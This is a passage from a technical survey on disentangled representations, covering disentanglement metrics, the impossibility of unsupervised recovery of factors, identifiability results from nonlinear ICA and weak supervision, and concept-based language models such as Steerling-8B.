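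Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with decision trees as the best all-round choice, although it takes the most computation. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found that the DCI disentanglement score can be too high when there are many more axes than factors. They mixed five factors on every axis, so the score should have been low. It was about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many axes as factors, but about 0.80 with ten times as many.

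They also examined the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with one axis and averages the correlations. It was the most common score in their review of 62 papers on recovering hidden factors. A representation that had kept only one factor got a perfect MCC. Pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many axes as examples, because with so many axes some will match a factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues recommend also calculating every score for a random representation of the same size, to show how much of a result is due to chance.

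### When the factors are correlated

Synthetic datasets usually contain every combination of factors equally often. In datasets where factors are correlated, many scores are lower even when the model is not at fault.

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) illustrates this with fruit. An axis that encodes only shape still gives some information about colour, because a banana is probably yellow. Suppose half the fruit in a dataset are bananas, 90% of them yellow and the rest red, and half are strawberries, 90% of them red and the rest yellow. A perfect shape axis then carries 1 bit about shape and 0.53 bits about colour, and the reverse holds for a perfect colour axis. MIG is therefore 1 − 0.53 = 0.47, even though the representation has no fault.

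Almudévar and Ortega propose two scores that avoid this:

minimality = I(axis; factor) / I(axis; image)

sufficiency = I(axis; factor) / H(factor)

Minimality is the share of an axis's information that concerns its own factor, and sufficiency is the share of the factor that the axis captures. In the fruit example, both are 1 for both axes. The scores were also tested on 36 encoders for each of three datasets. As the factors were made more dependent, sufficiency remained a good predictor of how accurately a classifier could recover a factor from a single axis, while the other scores became much worse predictors.

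Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, instead test statistically whether an axis is still related to a factor once all the other factors are known. Among bananas alone, for example, an axis that encodes only shape is unrelated to colour, so it passes. Their score, T-MEX, is the number of test results that differ from the expected pattern, so lower is better.

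None of the scores Joshi and colleagues examined, including T-MEX, passed all four of their tests. As the factors became more correlated, MCC rose to as much as 0.97 for a representation that mixed them, while DCI disentanglement fell close to zero for even moderate mixing. The R² of a predictor that uses all the axes together was the most robust to correlation, but it doesn't show whether any factor has its own axis.

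No formula can score disentanglement properly if two factors never vary separately in the test images. If every banana were yellow and every strawberry red, a shape axis and a colour axis would be identical on these images, so the test needs images where shape and colour vary separately. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) describes models trained on correlated data and scored on test sets without the correlation. In these tests, methods that imposed independence too simply had low mutual information but lost information about the factors. Methods that avoided such constraints kept more of that information but also had more redundancy.

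### Reading a single axis

A high overall score doesn't show that any particular axis is disentangled. If ten axes are equally important and DCI disentanglement is 0.9, nine of them could each capture a single factor while the tenth mixes every factor equally. A reader who wants to interpret one axis needs the disentanglement score for that axis, Dⱼ.

Even a Dⱼ of 1 covers only the labelled factors. When Almudévar and Ortega added unrelated noise to every axis, only minimality fell among the scores they compared. Dⱼ also measures how an axis's importance is divided among the factors, regardless of how large that importance is. Carbonneau and colleagues found that DCI disentanglement was above 0.3 for pure noise when they used a linear predictor.

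If one axis has a Dⱼ close to 1 and also predicts object size accurately, a reader can conclude that, on images like the test images, this axis tracks size and carries little information about the other labelled factors. The completeness score measures whether size also appears on other axes. A high MIG doesn't show that an axis carries little information about other factors. If a single axis encoded both size and colour perfectly and the other axes were empty, MIG would be 1 and DCI disentanglement would be 0.

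## Can the true factors be found from unlabelled data alone?

Without labels, a user can't compute a disentanglement score and has to trust the training method to find the right axes. Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee this for all data. For any set of independent factors, another set generates exactly the same images, and each factor in the second set mixes all the factors in the first.

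### The theorem

The theorem assumes that images arise in two steps. The first step draws d independent factors z₁ to z_d, so that p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ). The second step draws an image x from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on those factors.

If there are at least two factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f that turn a list of factor values into another such list and meet two conditions:

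P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u

∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every u

Under the first condition, the new factors ẑ = f(z) have the same distribution as the old ones, so they are also independent. Under the second, changing any old factor changes every new factor, which Locatello and colleagues call complete entanglement.

A decoder for the new factors can undo f and then generate the image as before, so the two models define the same probability distribution over images. An encoder that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z is completely entangled with respect to ẑ, and the images don't show which set of factors is the true one.

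More unlabelled images don't resolve the ambiguity about the true factors, even if the dataset is infinite. With enough labelled examples, by contrast, even a simple classifier that copies the labels of the most similar images can approach the best possible accuracy.

### Two factors and a 45-degree rotation

Suppose every image shows a disc, and the discs differ only in size z₁ and brightness z₂. The two factors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

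ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

A disc with a size of 1.2 and a brightness of 0.4 has the new values ẑ₁ = 1.13 and ẑ₂ = −0.57. If only its size increases by 1, ẑ₁ rises by 0.71 and ẑ₂ falls by 0.71. If only its brightness increases by 1, both rise by 0.71. Each new axis therefore mixes size and brightness.

The distribution of the factors is unchanged because their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin:

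p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

Rotation preserves distance from the origin, since ẑ₁² + ẑ₂² = ½(z₁ + z₂)² + ½(z₂ − z₁)² = z₁² + z₂². The new factors are therefore also independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

The new decoder calculates the size as (ẑ₁ − ẑ₂)/√2 and the brightness as (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2, then draws the disc. For the values 1.13 and −0.57, it draws the same disc as before. If we sample ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ at random, we get the same mix of large, small, bright and dark discs as if we had sampled size and brightness.

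Size and brightness are also mathematically no more basic than the new factors. In the second model, ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are the basic factors and size is a mixture of them.

### From bell curves to any distribution

For most other distributions, a plain rotation doesn't keep the factors independent. If two independent factors are uniform between 0 and 1, their values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates depend on each other because when one is at its maximum, the other can take only one value.

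The proof avoids this problem by converting the factors to bell curves before rotating them:

1. The function g replaces each factor value with its percentile, gᵢ(z) = P(zᵢ ≤ the observed value). The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. The function h replaces each percentile with the value at that percentile of a bell curve.
3. An orthogonal matrix A with no zero entries rotates or reflects the bell-curve values.
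4. The inverses of h and g convert each result back to the original kind of factor.

Together, the steps give

f(z) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A · h(g(z))))

For two uniform factors, step 1 changes nothing. The table follows one pair of values through a 45-degree rotation.

| | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Original factors | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Converted to bell curves | 1.28 | 0.00 |
| Rotated | 0.91 | −0.91 |
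| Converted back | 0.82 | 0.18 |

If the first original factor falls to 0.60 and the second stays at 0.50, both new factors change, to 0.57 and 0.43. Steps 1, 2 and 4 treat each factor separately, so only the matrix in step 3 mixes them. None of its entries is zero, so every new factor depends on every old one. The bell-curve variables stay independent after step 3, as in the disc example, and step 4 restores the original distributions.

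With two factors, rotation by any angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees works. For more factors, Locatello and colleagues use A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1. For three factors and v = (1, 1, 1)/√3, each new bell-curve value is one third of the corresponding old value minus two thirds of the sum of the other two. Other choices of v give infinitely many more solutions.

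### Why linear mixtures are different

Statisticians studied a similar problem long before disentanglement. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as the voices of several speakers from the recordings of several microphones. In linear ICA, each recording is a weighted sum of the sources:

x = As

Unlabelled data are enough here if at most one source is normally distributed. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) traces this result to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s and gives a short proof for smooth distributions.

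The proof is easiest to follow with two sources. Whitening the recordings leaves only a rotation (or reflection) to find. Suppose an algorithm picks a rotation that is wrong by an angle θ, but its two outputs y₁ and y₂ are still independent. If q₁ and q₂ are the logarithms of the true sources' densities, the log density of the outputs is

q₁(y₁ cos θ + y₂ sin θ) + q₂(−y₁ sin θ + y₂ cos θ)

Because the outputs are independent, this must equal a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂. Differentiating such a sum first by y₁ and then by y₂ gives zero, so

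sin θ cos θ · (q₁″ − q₂″) = 0

For a bell curve with variance 1, q″ is −1 everywhere. If both sources follow this curve, the bracket is always zero and every angle is possible. For any other smooth distribution, q″ varies, so the bracket is nonzero somewhere and sin θ cos θ must be zero. The error θ is then a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or reverses their signs.

The sources' order therefore remains unknown. Their scale is also unknown, because doubling a source and halving its weights gives the same recordings, but neither order nor scale matters much for separating two voices.

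An algorithm can find the right rotation by looking for the outputs that least resemble bell curves, since a sum of independent sources tends to look more like a bell curve than the sources do. One measure of the difference is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve, −1.2 for a uniform source and −0.6 for an equally weighted sum of two independent uniform sources.

### The nonlinear result of 1999

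The sources are no longer recoverable once the mixing can be any nonlinear function. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that this case always has infinitely many solutions, which differ by much more than order and scale.

They generalised a construction that Darmois had published in 1952. For two observed variables, it gives

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁)

y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

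Suppose x₁ is a person's height and x₂ is their weight. Then y₁ is the person's height percentile, and y₂ is their weight percentile among people of the same height. These are independent, because knowing a person's height doesn't help us predict whether they are heavy or light for that height. Starting with weight instead gives a different pair of independent components. If independence is the only test, any observed variable could count as one of the sources, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd.

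Requiring factors that don't follow a bell curve solves the linear problem but not the nonlinear one. A nonlinear function can give each component any distribution, so the shape of a distribution no longer helps identify the true factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the usual VAE's bell-curve prior leaves the rotation ambiguity of the linear case in place, and its nonlinear decoder adds the ambiguity of the nonlinear case.

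Locatello and colleagues' theorem covers only independent factors, though they expected a similar result for dependent ones. In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the Darmois construction produces independent components even when the true sources depend on each other. They conclude that no fixed prior on the latent values is enough to make the sources identifiable.

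Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the 2019 theorem's argument as a slight variation on Darmois's construction. Locatello lists more differences in a later thesis. The theorem shows that the alternative factors are completely entangled with the true ones, whereas the 1999 result constructs alternative solutions without showing this. The theorem also allows random noise in the images and doesn't require an image to have as many numbers as there are factors. The obstacle was therefore well known, but the theorem states it in a form that applies directly to VAEs.

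### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem shows that an entangled alternative always exists, but a particular method may never learn it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, stress that their result concerns arbitrary datasets and does not account for any structure real data may have. A method with suitable built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, may find the true factors.

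To find the true factors from unlabelled data, a method must prefer some solutions to others, and its preference must suit the data. In the disc example, a method might always choose size and brightness over their mixtures, ẑ₁ and ẑ₂. This choice is right if size and brightness are the true factors, but the method would receive the same images and make the same choice if the true factors were ẑ₁ and ẑ₂, and it would then be wrong.

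Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) tested this with 720 models in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They generated artificial data from three, six or nine known factors and trained normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that can calculate the exact probability of each example. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but ordinary flows consistently failed to recover the factors. Flows with an added penalty that encouraged different latent axes to change the data in perpendicular directions came much closer, and often recovered the factors almost perfectly.

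Simon and colleagues present their work as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It challenges the broad claim but not the theorem, because their proof relies on assumptions that the theorem does not make. The proof assumes that the true factors have perpendicular effects and that every combination of factor values can occur, along with some technical conditions. They built their artificial data to satisfy the two main assumptions.

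The separate noise on each axis of an ordinary VAE is also a built-in assumption. When Simon and colleagues replaced this noise with a more flexible kind in a β-VAE, the average DCI disentanglement score on 3D Shapes fell from 0.53 to 0.18, although the new model could match the prior more closely.

Other kinds of assumptions can also make recovery possible. In *Beyond ICA*, Wu (2026) proves a recovery result for unlabelled data when the decoder is made of linear pieces and the latent values follow a mixture of bell curves. The basic result can leave the latent axes linearly mixed, and ruling this out requires a further condition on the bell curves.

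### What can a traversal tell us?

A latent traversal gives information about the model, but neither a traversal nor a good fit to unlabelled images shows that an axis matches a true factor of the data. In the disc example, both models fit perfectly, have independent axes, and can rebuild every image equally well. This helps explain why Locatello and colleagues found no unsupervised measure that reliably picked out the disentangled models.

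The ambiguity is worse than concurvity in additive models, where equally good models can make different predictions for unusual inputs. The two disc models assign the same probability to every possible image, so collecting unusual images wouldn't help. Choosing between them would require other information, such as labels or a way to change a disc's size without changing its brightness.

People often supply this information when they look at a traversal. If an axis makes discs larger and brighter together, a viewer can see that it mixes two properties because they already think of size and brightness as separate, not because of how well the model fits the data.

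The judgement is much harder when nobody knows the factors in advance. Suppose moving along an axis learned from microscope images makes a cell's nucleus larger and its stain darker. One biological process may cause both changes, or the axis may mix two unrelated processes. To justify naming the axis after a single process, a biologist needs evidence from outside the model, such as an experiment that changes only that process.

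Retraining the model with a different random seed can help detect a failure to find the true factors. Wu notes that two training runs on the same data can produce entirely different mechanisms if the model isn't identifiable. If the axes differ between runs, at least one run has probably missed the true factors. If the axes agree, the runs may still have found the same wrong factors.

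## What extra information makes the factors recoverable?

Unlabelled images alone can't rule out entangled factors, so a method that guarantees recovery needs further information or assumptions. Labels are the most direct kind of information, but researchers have also proved guarantees for weaker kinds, such as the time of each measurement or pairs of pictures from the same scene.

### What recovery means

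As in linear ICA, even the best guarantees do not determine the order or scale of the factors, which is called identifiability up to permutation and rescaling. Nonlinear results usually also allow each axis to be a curved function of its factor, such as its logarithm, as long as it depends on no other factor.

Linear identifiability is weaker. It means that an invertible matrix A relates the representations of any two models that fit the data perfectly:

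z′ = Az

A linear classifier that works on one representation then has an equally good counterpart on the other. But each axis of z′ can mix every axis of z, so a single axis has no fixed meaning. The 45-degree rotation of size and brightness is one such matrix.

### Using a label or a time stamp

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, introduced the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. It uses an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or a time index, that comes with each example. The prior depends on this variable:

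p(z|u) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ|u)

The factors must be independent for each value of u, but their distributions change with u. The decoder stays the same.

Suppose u records which of two factories made a disc. In the first factory, size and brightness both have a variance of 1. In the second, the variance of size is 4. After a 45-degree rotation, the covariance of the two new axes is

½ · (variance of brightness − variance of size)

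This covariance is 0 for the first factory and −1.5 for the second, where the new axes have a correlation of −0.6. They aren't independent for every value of u, so the model can't use them. If only the average size and brightness differed between factories, the covariance would stay at zero and the rotation would remain possible. Khemakhem and colleagues prove in general that the linear ambiguity remains if the factors follow bell curves and only their means change.

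Two factories are enough to exclude this rotation, but the theorem must also exclude nonlinear mixtures. If k parameters describe the distribution of each of n factors, u must take at least nk + 1 values, and the parameters must change in sufficiently different ways across those values. For example, five factors with changing means and variances (n = 5, k = 2) require 11 values. The decoder must also be one-to-one. Under these and some technical conditions, the iVAE recovers the factors up to their order and a separate function applied to each.

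Khemakhem and colleagues tested this on artificial time series with five factors, divided into 40 segments of 1,000 samples, using the segment number as u. The iVAE's mean correlation with the true factors was above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE did not recover them well.

Time-contrastive learning, an earlier nonlinear ICA method, trains a classifier to predict which time segment each data point came from and uses the classifier's hidden layer as the representation. It failed when a single measurement was enough to identify the segment, because the classifier could then do this without separating the factors. The iVAE avoids this problem by modelling the whole distribution of the data.

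Khemakhem and colleagues extended their theorem to discrete observations, but later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments suggest that the factors may still be recoverable from such data.

### Pairs of images that share factors

Pairs of consecutive video frames often differ in only a few factors. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proved that pairs like these can be enough to recover the factors, even if nobody records which ones changed.

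Suppose two discs have the same brightness, but their sizes are 1.2 and 2.2. Their values differ on both rotated axes, so a model that has to keep one axis constant within each pair can't use those axes.

The theorem assumes independent, continuous factors and a smooth, invertible process that turns them into images. The user must know how many factors change in each pair. If two pairs are chosen at random, there must also be some chance, for every factor, that it is the only one that stays constant within both pairs. If size and brightness always changed together, for example, the pairs wouldn't be enough to separate them. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, had analysed related kinds of information, including pairs that match on a known factor and pairs ranked by a known factor.

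Locatello and colleagues' practical method, Ada-GVAE, also estimates how many factors changed. It encodes both images, calculates the KL divergence between their posteriors on each axis, and sets a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest divergence. If the divergences on four axes are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 3.1, the threshold is 1.6, so the method treats the first three axes as shared. It averages the two posteriors on each shared axis, so the model has to encode the same value for both images.

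"Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises" compares 6,000 weakly supervised models, trained on five datasets, with 9,000 unsupervised ones. Ada-GVAE was consistently better disentangled, especially when few factors changed between paired images. Its reconstruction error also helped identify good models. Models chosen by this error, without labels, were competitive with unsupervised models chosen using all the labels. This largely solves the selection problem that unsupervised methods face, at least on these datasets.

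The evidence is weaker for ordinary video, because the researchers used the known factors to construct the pairs. Even the photographs of a robotic arm came from a dataset with known factors. An older method that relies on information about which factor changed got worse when other factors changed too, so incomplete information can do harm.

### How few labels are enough?

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained more than 52,000 models on four datasets, using either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. A hundred images are at most 0.5% of each dataset.

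One approach uses a small set of labelled images only to choose among models trained without labels. On dSprites, MIG and DCI scores computed from 100 labelled images generally agreed well with the full test scores, although disentanglement scores are noisy with so few labels. The other approach adds a loss that trains each of the first few latent axes to predict one labelled factor. It uses 90 of the 100 images for this training and the other 10 to choose a model.

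With 100 exact labels, the second approach produced the best model in 70.5% of comparisons. With imprecise labels, it still did so in 64.8% of comparisons when the researchers reduced each factor to at most five values, and in 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. When they labelled only two factors, the two approaches did equally well. A network trained only on the labelled images did worse than methods that also used the unlabelled ones.

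### Interventions and sparse changes

Causal representation learning also tries to recover factors, but it often allows them to influence one another or share a cause. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) call a set of factors disentangled if someone can change each one without changing the others, even if the factors are correlated. Shape and colour are correlated in a bowl of bananas and strawberries, but painting a strawberry yellow doesn't change its shape.

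Painting the strawberry is an intervention, because it sets a factor's value regardless of its usual causes. Many guarantees in this field require datasets from different environments, such as one dataset for each kind of intervention. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* that most of these guarantees need about as many environments as latent dimensions. That may be feasible for a robot with six joints, but it is hardly feasible for a model with thousands of latent dimensions.

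Sparsity is another possible source of information. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) divide a language model's responses into classes of behaviour and assume that changing a single concept is sometimes enough to move an input from one class to another. In their running example, a model predicts from a biography whether a person earns a six-figure salary, and its answer depends on occupation and gender. Some pairs of biographies differ only in occupation but get different answers. If the axes were rotated so that each mixed occupation and gender, the same change would require moving along both axes at once.

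One method looks for pairs of inputs from two classes that differ along only one learned axis. It recovers the concepts, up to permutation and rescaling, if they affect the model's behaviour through weighted sums and if, for every concept, some pair of classes has inputs that differ only in that concept. On artificial data with two or three concepts, its DCI disentanglement was between 0.89 and 1.0, compared with at most 0.54 for autoencoder baselines.

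### Restricting the decoder

Assumptions about the decoder can also exclude wrong factors. An additive decoder draws an image as a sum of separate images:

x = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

For example, f₁ might draw a red ball and f₂ a blue one. As in the proof for linear ICA, second derivatives exclude most rotations. After a 45-degree rotation, the decoder is still additive only if f₁ and f₂ have the same constant second derivative at each pixel, so one pixel where this fails is enough to exclude the rotation.

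*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) gives a general analysis and reports experiments in which additivity was crucial. An additive decoder can also draw new combinations. If the training images show each ball in every position, but never both balls on the left, the decoder can still draw that arrangement by adding its drawings of the two balls. But if each ball needs two coordinates, additivity separates the balls from each other, not the coordinates within each ball. The sum is also inaccurate when one ball hides part of the other.

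Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, require instead that equal steps in the latent space change the output by roughly equal amounts. If the process that generates the images also has this property, and the autoencoder reconstructs them perfectly, the map from true factors to learned ones nearly preserves distances, so it is close to a rotation, apart from shifts and reflections. Linear ICA can then undo the rotation if the factors are independent and aren't normally distributed.

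Moving a white square across a black background fits this assumption, because each small step changes the same number of pixels. Changing the square's size fits less well, because a larger square has a longer edge, so each step changes more pixels.

Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders on four image datasets. The average score for whether each axis captures only one factor rose from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE. But β-VAE scored higher on whether each factor is on only one axis (0.55 against 0.40). They used labels to choose the settings, so a user without labels should not expect to match these figures.

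They also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large model trained on microscope images of cells. The task was to recognise cells in which researchers had altered a gene, using images from new experimental plates. For the gene MTOR, ICA raised the average AUC from 0.663 to 0.705. Whitening alone gave 0.690, and whitening followed by a random rotation gave 0.679, so the particular rotation mattered. This suggests that ICA helped to separate biological differences from differences between plates, but it doesn't show that each axis corresponds to a single biological process.

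### Recovering only the concepts that matter

Rajendran and colleagues try to recover only a few chosen concepts rather than every factor. They assume that each concept is a direction a in some latent space, so its value is a · z, a weighted sum of the latent coordinates z. For example, an image has a certain redness if this sum equals a given number b.

The method needs one general dataset and several others filtered by concept, such as one containing mostly dark red objects. The filtering can be imprecise. If its errors follow a bell curve with variance σ², the log of the ratio between the filtered and general densities is

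−(a · z − b)² / (2σ²) + constant

A network can learn this ratio by distinguishing filtered examples from general ones. Its last layer has the same form as this equation, which pushes the network to represent the concept as a weighted sum.

Typically, n + 2 datasets are enough to recover n concepts. Five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions would need seven datasets instead of about 1,000. The datasets must combine the concepts in sufficiently different ways, and for any two concepts, at least one dataset must filter by the first but not the second. The guarantee then covers each concept's value up to a shift and a change of scale, but nothing outside the chosen concepts.

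In tests on artificial data with two to four concepts and three to eight latent dimensions, the mean correlation between the recovered and true concept values was between 0.86 and 0.98. Another experiment adjusted the activations of the language model LLaMA-7B to try to make it more truthful. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an existing method. The adjustment also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its loss from 2.16 to 2.61. This experiment relied on the assumption that the model already represented truthfulness as a direction, so it didn't test the recovery theorem.

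### What do separately trained large models share?

A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying the matching entries of two lists of numbers, one for the text so far and one for the token, and adding the products. If the lists are (2, 1) and (1, 3), the score is 5. Adding the text's second number to its first, and subtracting the token's first number from its second, gives (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the score is still 5. A second model whose lists differed from the first model's in this way for every text and token would make all the same predictions.

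*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that two models of this type with identical predictions can differ only by such linear changes. The theorem requires that the models have lists of the same length and use every dimension of the space. This property is called linear identifiability, and it covers only the last layer.

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and nearly equal predictions guarantee much less about their representations than exactly equal ones would. Similarly, equally accurate additive models can have different curves. The usual training loss barely changes when a very unlikely answer becomes even less likely, but such a change can alter the representation a lot. Nielsen and colleagues prove that models have similar representations if they closely agree on their logits (the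 scores that are converted into probabilities).

One experiment trained student networks to copy either the probabilities or the logits of teacher networks that classified images. On artificial pictures of birds, linear classifiers could recover attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's last layer. When students copied only the probabilities, linear classifiers recovered these attributes only slightly more accurately than the 3% expected from guessing. For one group of students that copied the logits, attribute accuracy was 17 percentage points below the teacher's, although these students classified the birds themselves less accurately.

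Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained Pythia language models with 160 million parameters. After the best reordering of axes, the average difference between their representations was 21.9% of the diameter of the latent space. The best rotation reduced this to 15.0%, and even the best linear map left a difference of 13.1%. ICA, which didn't use matched examples from the two models, reduced it only to 20.2%, a quarter of the improvement that rotation allowed. For one pair of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, ICA achieved 59% of the improvement that rotation allowed.

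Nelson and colleagues use "statistical identifiability" to mean consistency between training runs and "structural identifiability" to mean agreement with the true factors. Comparing the two Pythia models tests only statistical identifiability.

### A recovered factor may have no name

The true factors aren't necessarily concepts that people use. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an apple, whose appearance depends on biological processes that most people can't describe, though they notice that it is red. Which concepts are useful also depends on the reader, since a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" and a patient may never have heard of it.

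They describe interpretability as a matter of transferring names. Imagine a person who can turn a knob for each concept and watch the model's axes. If turning the "size" knob moves one axis in a predictable way, the person can call that axis "size". This requires two conditions:

1. Each axis that the person is meant to read depends on only one concept, apart from random noise.
2. As the concept increases, the axis rises steadily or falls steadily on average.

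Marconato and colleagues call this alignment and prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second condition is an extra requirement. Suppose sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 give axis values of 3, 1, 4 and 2. The axis contains all the information about size and nothing else, but a reader can't tell from a higher value whether an object is larger.

A continuous, one-to-one function of a single number either always increases or always decreases. An axis that recovers a continuous factor through such a function is therefore aligned with that factor, but the reader may not have a word for the factor.

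Labels help connect axes with names, but they don't ensure alignment. Marconato and colleagues describe networks trained on labels for shape and size, using pictures with every shape in the centre. When the shapes later appear near two opposite corners, the "shape" and "size" axes can reveal which corner a shape is in. Marconato and colleagues prove that an aligned representation doesn't leak information in this way. The people who supplied the labels may also have used a word differently from the reader of the explanation.

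### Which assumptions can be checked?

| Source of information | Main assumption | Can a user check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variable | The factors are independent for each value of u | Only partly, because the data show that groups differ but not whether the hidden factors are independent |
| Image pairs | Some factors stay constant | Yes, if the user controls what changes between pictures |
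| Labels | The labels match the intended factors | Yes, by labelling more images |
| Sparse changes | One concept is sometimes enough to change the behaviour | Not without knowing the concepts |
| Additive decoder | Each image is a sum of parts | A poor fit is evidence against it, but a good fit doesn't prove it |
| Distance-preserving process | Equal steps in the factors change the image equally | Not without knowing the factors |
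| Last layer of a language model | The model uses every dimension | Yes, from its weights and activations |

In a case study of why Llama-3.1-8B refuses some requests, Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify their sparsity assumption because the true concepts are unknown. Nelson and colleagues also note that measuring how well a network preserves distances is difficult, although users can train it several times and compare the results.

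A user who can intervene can test the recovered axes without verifying every assumption behind them. For example, the operator of a robotic arm can move one joint, keep everything else still and see whether only one axis changes. Repeating this with the other joints in different positions would show whether the result holds more widely.

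## Do these designs work inside large language models?

Language models are hard to make interpretable by design because nobody can list in advance all the concepts they need, and dozens of layers separate the input from the output. The designs built so far add a readable structure at one or two points in the network, usually near the output, and leave the rest opaque.

### How Steerling-8B adds up its concepts

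Steerling-8B, built by the company Guide Labs, is a diffusion language model, which starts with blank positions and fills them in over several steps, 64 tokens at a time. At each position, the network's layers produce a list of activations, h. An ordinary language model would turn h directly into a logit for each possible token. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of 33,732 concept vectors, one for each named concept. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and show how strongly the model detects each concept. The second part, û, is a similar sum over about three times as many concepts that the model learned by itself and that have no names. The last part, ε, is whatever remains. The logit for a token y is then

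logit = k̂ · w + û · w + ε · w

where w is the token's own list of weights. In the final version of the model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the top concepts for part of the answer included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and, less obviously, "Small Number Representations".

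This last step is addition, so it meets the first two SENN conditions (P1 and P2) exactly. The weight that links a concept to a given token is constant, so the condition on steady relevance scores (P3) holds automatically. However, the model is additive only in its concepts, not in its input words.

As in other self-explaining networks, the exact sum guarantees very little by itself. The Guide Labs researchers define ε as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts would add up to h even if the concept vectors were random. Switching off a concept such as "Risk and Danger" therefore changes the output only if the user holds ε fixed. If the model recalculates ε, the new ε includes exactly what the user removed, and the output stays the same.

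The image classifier FaCT has no such remainder. The Guide Labs researchers tried leaving the remainder out of a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept it.

### Where the names come from

The Guide Labs researchers built the concept library from 6.6 million documents, which they split into 44 million short chunks. An existing language model wrote about 500 million tags for the chunks, such as "video games" or "technical explanation". An algorithm then grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. The researchers discarded incoherent clusters, used a language model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled the full training data.

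The labels say which concepts occur in a chunk but not at which tokens. Training therefore combines the token-level values k₁, k₂ and so on into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…

Two tokens with values of 0.5 give a combined value of 0.75. The model can satisfy a label by activating the concept at any token in the chunk, so the labels alone don't ensure that the concept activates at the right token.

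To check the names, nine people looked at lists of words that were unusually common in text with a given label. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 concepts, people also rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing the names' source. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and at most 2.72 for names of similar but different concepts. The names did well, but these checks used labelled text and didn't measure what the concept values inside Steerling-8B respond to.

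### How much of the prediction has a name?

The Guide Labs researchers measure the concepts' share of a prediction as

(|k̂ · w| + |û · w|) / (|k̂ · w| + |û · w| + |ε · w|)

The average for Steerling-8B is 0.876. This figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of the prediction a person can read.

Because the formula uses absolute values, it can also give the concepts a high share when their contributions cancel out. If the named part contributes +5, the unnamed part −5 and the remainder +1, the concepts' share is 10/11, or about 0.91, even though the total is 1, the same as the remainder alone.

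### What does the concept module cost?

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, most of them released in 2023 and 2024, scored between 48.2% and 67.3% and averaged 57.8%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the concepts alone.

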